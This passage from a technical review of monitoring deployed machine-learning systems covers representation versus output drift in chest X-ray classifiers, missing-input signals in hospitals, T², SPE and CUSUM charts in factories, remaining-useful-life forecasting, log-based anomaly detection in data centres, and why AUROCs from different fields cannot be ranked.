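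The effect could depend on the measure. When the model moved to academic hospitals, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while its average precision fell by 0.26. Subasri and colleagues chose scenarios that seemed likely to cause harm and simulated deployment on past records, so their results show that harmful drift can be detected but can't be used to estimate how many ordinary drift alarms would indicate harmful drift.

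#### Changing the representation without changing the output

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested the link more directly, by constructing drift that could not do any harm. A classifier's last layer usually computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the latent representation. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

so the outputs stay exactly the same. Suppose a layer adds two numbers. Moving the representation from (2, 3) to (12, −7) is a large change, but the output is 5 both times.

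The researchers applied such changes to two public chest X-ray classifiers, each with 1,024 numbers in its representation. A monitor that used PCA on the representation raised an alarm in all six tests, and one that used the outputs raised none. Both monitors were correct about what they measured, but an operator could have learned only from the second that the classifier's predictions had not changed.

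They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, adding noise or rotating the image. The PCA monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-positive rates of 3% to 7%. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation lay in directions that had no effect on the five outputs studied.

Badea and colleagues tested whether each signal predicted harm by using it to estimate how much the Brier score would worsen under kinds of alteration left out of the fitting. The average shift in the predicted probabilities did best, with a mean error of 0.0068. Simply guessing the average worsening in the other cases gave an error of 0.0148, and the PCA signals did no better. For loss of AUROC, however, a PCA signal had the smallest error, 43% below that of the guess, while the shift in probabilities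 had an error 63% above it.

Part of this reversal follows from the definitions. Adding the same amount to every patient's score changes the predicted probabilities, which affects the Brier score. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how patients are ranked. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before choosing a drift signal.

The two classifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. They repeated the experiment with two better networks and again found that representations could change without affecting the outputs, but this time the PCA signals beat the simple guess for the Brier score. All the alterations were artificial, so a hospital should not expect the 97% and 52% alarm rates.

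#### Missing and late inputs

The best evidence from deployed systems concerns much simpler signals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in a large healthcare organisation. Their models and thresholds did not change during the study. Calibration drifted in all four, often before their ability to rank patients detectably declined. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, while outcomes arrived too slowly to give early warning. Degradation was more strongly associated with changes in how staff worked and when data became available than with changes in the patient population.

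Four systems are too few to estimate how reliable these signals are, and an association doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline. The finding fits the Toronto study, where accuracy fell as doctors changed how often they ordered blood tests. Counting missing inputs is easy, so a hospital could start with that before building anything more elaborate.

In medicine, how much harm a false alarm does depends on who receives it. A drift alarm may only lead a technical team to label some recent cases, while an alert about a patient goes to staff on the ward. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* recounts that a widely used sepsis algorithm produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care or wasted emergency teams' time.

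### Industrial equipment

Factories have long monitored many sensors at once by combining two scores. The first is Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, and the second is the squared prediction error, or SPE. Both start from PCA on readings taken while the plant worked normally. If x is a standardised reading and the columns of P are the k directions that PCA keeps, then the coordinates are t = Pᵀx, and

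T² = Σ tᵢ² / λᵢ,

SPE = ‖x − Pt‖²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the normal readings along direction i. T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance in the shortened space, so it ranks states exactly as a single-Gaussian novelty score does. SPE is the squared length of what the projection removes. It is therefore the same remedy suggested earlier for the robot whose wide-open gripper looked normal after PCA.

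Suppose a pump has two sensors, for speed and flow, whose standardised readings have a correlation of 0.95. PCA keeps the direction in which both rise together, which has a variance of 1.95, and drops the other direction, which has a variance of 0.05. If normal readings are Gaussian, limits of 6.6 for T² and 0.33 for SPE each give a false alarm on 1% of them.

| Speed and flow | T² | SPE | Result |
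|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | No alarm |
| (3, 3) | 9.2 | 0 | T² alarm: the pump is working unusually hard, with the usual flow for its speed |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | SPE alarm: the pump runs faster but moves less, perhaps because of a leak |

The two alarms need different responses. The second reading may be harmless if someone has asked for more output, but the third means the normal relation between speed and flow no longer holds. Because SPE is a sum over sensors, an engineer can look up which sensor contributes most. Here, speed and flow contribute 1 each, so the engineer can't tell from these contributions whether the pump is leaking or the speed sensor is wrong.

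A 1% false-positive rate per reading is too high for most plants. With one reading a minute, each score would raise about 14 false alarms a day. A CUSUM chart reduces them by adding up small deviations over time:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − a),

where a is an allowance for normal variation. With an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and an alarm at 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation sets off the alarm after about ten readings. Like the betting methods for drift, the chart combines weak evidence from many readings, but it does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Medical researchers have adopted these tools. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use control charts from manufacturing for medical AI, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites two clinical studies that used CUSUM.

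#### Forecasting the remaining life of a part

A factory with enough warning can order a part and repair a machine during a planned stop. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, define remaining useful life as the expected time until a machine first enters a set of failure states. It satisfies

R(s) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s) × R(s′),

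where R is zero once the machine has failed. This is almost the same calculation as for the looping software agent, except that it counts steps instead of probabilities. Suppose a healthy part has a 1% chance of becoming worn each day, and a worn part has a 10% chance of failing. A worn part then lasts 10 days on average, and a healthy one lasts 110.

The usual way to train such a forecast is to label each reading with the time left before the machine failed. This requires records that run until the failure, and a factory that replaces parts early has few of them. Temporal-difference training can also use incomplete records. Given readings from two consecutive days, the training target for the first day is one day plus the current estimate of the time left on the second. The same method can estimate the probability of each kind of failure.

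Yan and colleagues tested this on their own simulation and on C-MAPSS, a NASA benchmark of simulated jet engines. Their method predicted remaining life and the kind of failure better than the same network trained only on complete records, especially when complete records were scarce. They did not test it in a working plant, where maintenance crews may replace the parts that look worst. The fragments would then leave out the last days of the weakest parts, which could make the forecast too optimistic.

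### Data-centre operations

Computer operators monitored logs for signs of failure long before language models were in common use. *Log-based software monitoring* (Cândido, Aniche and van Deursen, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and described log analysis as a mature field, with failure prediction among its uses. Most systems handle metrics, logs and traces separately. Metrics are numbers such as processor load, logs are messages from the software, and traces follow a request from one service to another.

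Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuntimeSlicer*, combine all three into a single latent representation of the whole system, in these steps:

1. For each time window, an embedding model turns the metrics, the logs and the traces into one vector each.
2. A small network merges the three vectors into one.
3. Training pulls together the vectors of records from the same window, and those of windows that overlap in time. If labels are available, it also pushes normal and abnormal windows apart.
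4. A clustering method sorts the merged vectors into operating states, such as light and heavy traffic, and each state gets its own failure detector.

The last step addresses readings that are unusual but harmless. A processor load of 90% may be normal during a sale and alarming at night, and a separate density for each state can account for this difference.

In a preliminary test on records from an online shop, 97% of the alarms were correct and the detector found 81% of the abnormal windows. Finding the faulty component was harder, with an F1 score of 68%. This matches practitioners' experience. Naveed and colleagues found that locating the cause of a fault was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 of their 94 sources.

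These results don't establish that RuntimeSlicer works on a new system, because Zhang and colleagues list the test dataset, AIOps 2022, among their training sources. Their results table includes no competing method, and they support their representation with a t-SNE map, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are. The detector did worse in operating states that were rare in the training data. The test measured whether it recognised abnormal windows, not how early it could warn of a failure.

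The 97% figure would also be lower in a service where abnormal windows are rarer. If abnormal windows made up 10% of the test, the figure would drop to 24% in a service where one window in 1,000 is abnormal.

### How much evidence comes from live systems

Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool:

| Evaluation | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
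| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

The review excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment. Many academic papers on robots and agents would fail this test, so the counts describe production tools rather than all monitoring research. Even with this selection, only 12% of the sources report an evaluation in production.

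Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 come from outside the academic literature, and most are the websites of monitoring tools. The evidence is particularly thin for generative AI, where most sources are vendors' claims. Coralogix, for example, claims that over 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs. These numbers measure how widely a tool is used, but a buyer also needs to know how many failures it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Sentry's claim that its tool speeds up incident handling by 20% to 30% is more relevant, but no formal evaluation supports it.

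### Why AUROCs from different fields can't be ranked

Comparing fields fairly requires running the same monitor in several of them and measuring the results in the same way. ProbGuard's developers applied one Markov-chain method to household agents and simulated cars, but they mainly reported warning times for the cars and the share of unsafe runs for the agents, so the results have no common scale. The tests of DriftLens used one protocol for text, image and speech, although every monitored system was a classifier and all the drift was simulated. Naveed and colleagues mention evaluations that span several application domains, but they list transferring monitors between domains as an open problem.

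Without a common protocol, an AUROC of 0.87 for a car and 0.80 for an agent can't show which monitor is better. The mix of failures in a test can change the result even when the monitor stays the same. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 for obvious failures, such as a dropped object, and 0.60 for subtle ones, such as a weak grip. Pooled AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the share of each kind:

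| Share of obvious failures | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.68 |

A mix of easy and hard tasks can also raise the score, as in the software-repair example. The score depends on the definition of failure and on whether it covers single frames or complete runs.

A better starting point is to compare how much a new monitor improves on what operators in each field already have. The earlier checklist gives suitable baselines for cars and agents, and a hospital could use a count of missing inputs. Each study would have to test both monitors at a false-positive rate that its operators could tolerate. The improvements still wouldn't be strictly comparable, since catching 5% more failures may be easy in one field and very hard in another. They would at least show where a new monitor is worth adopting.
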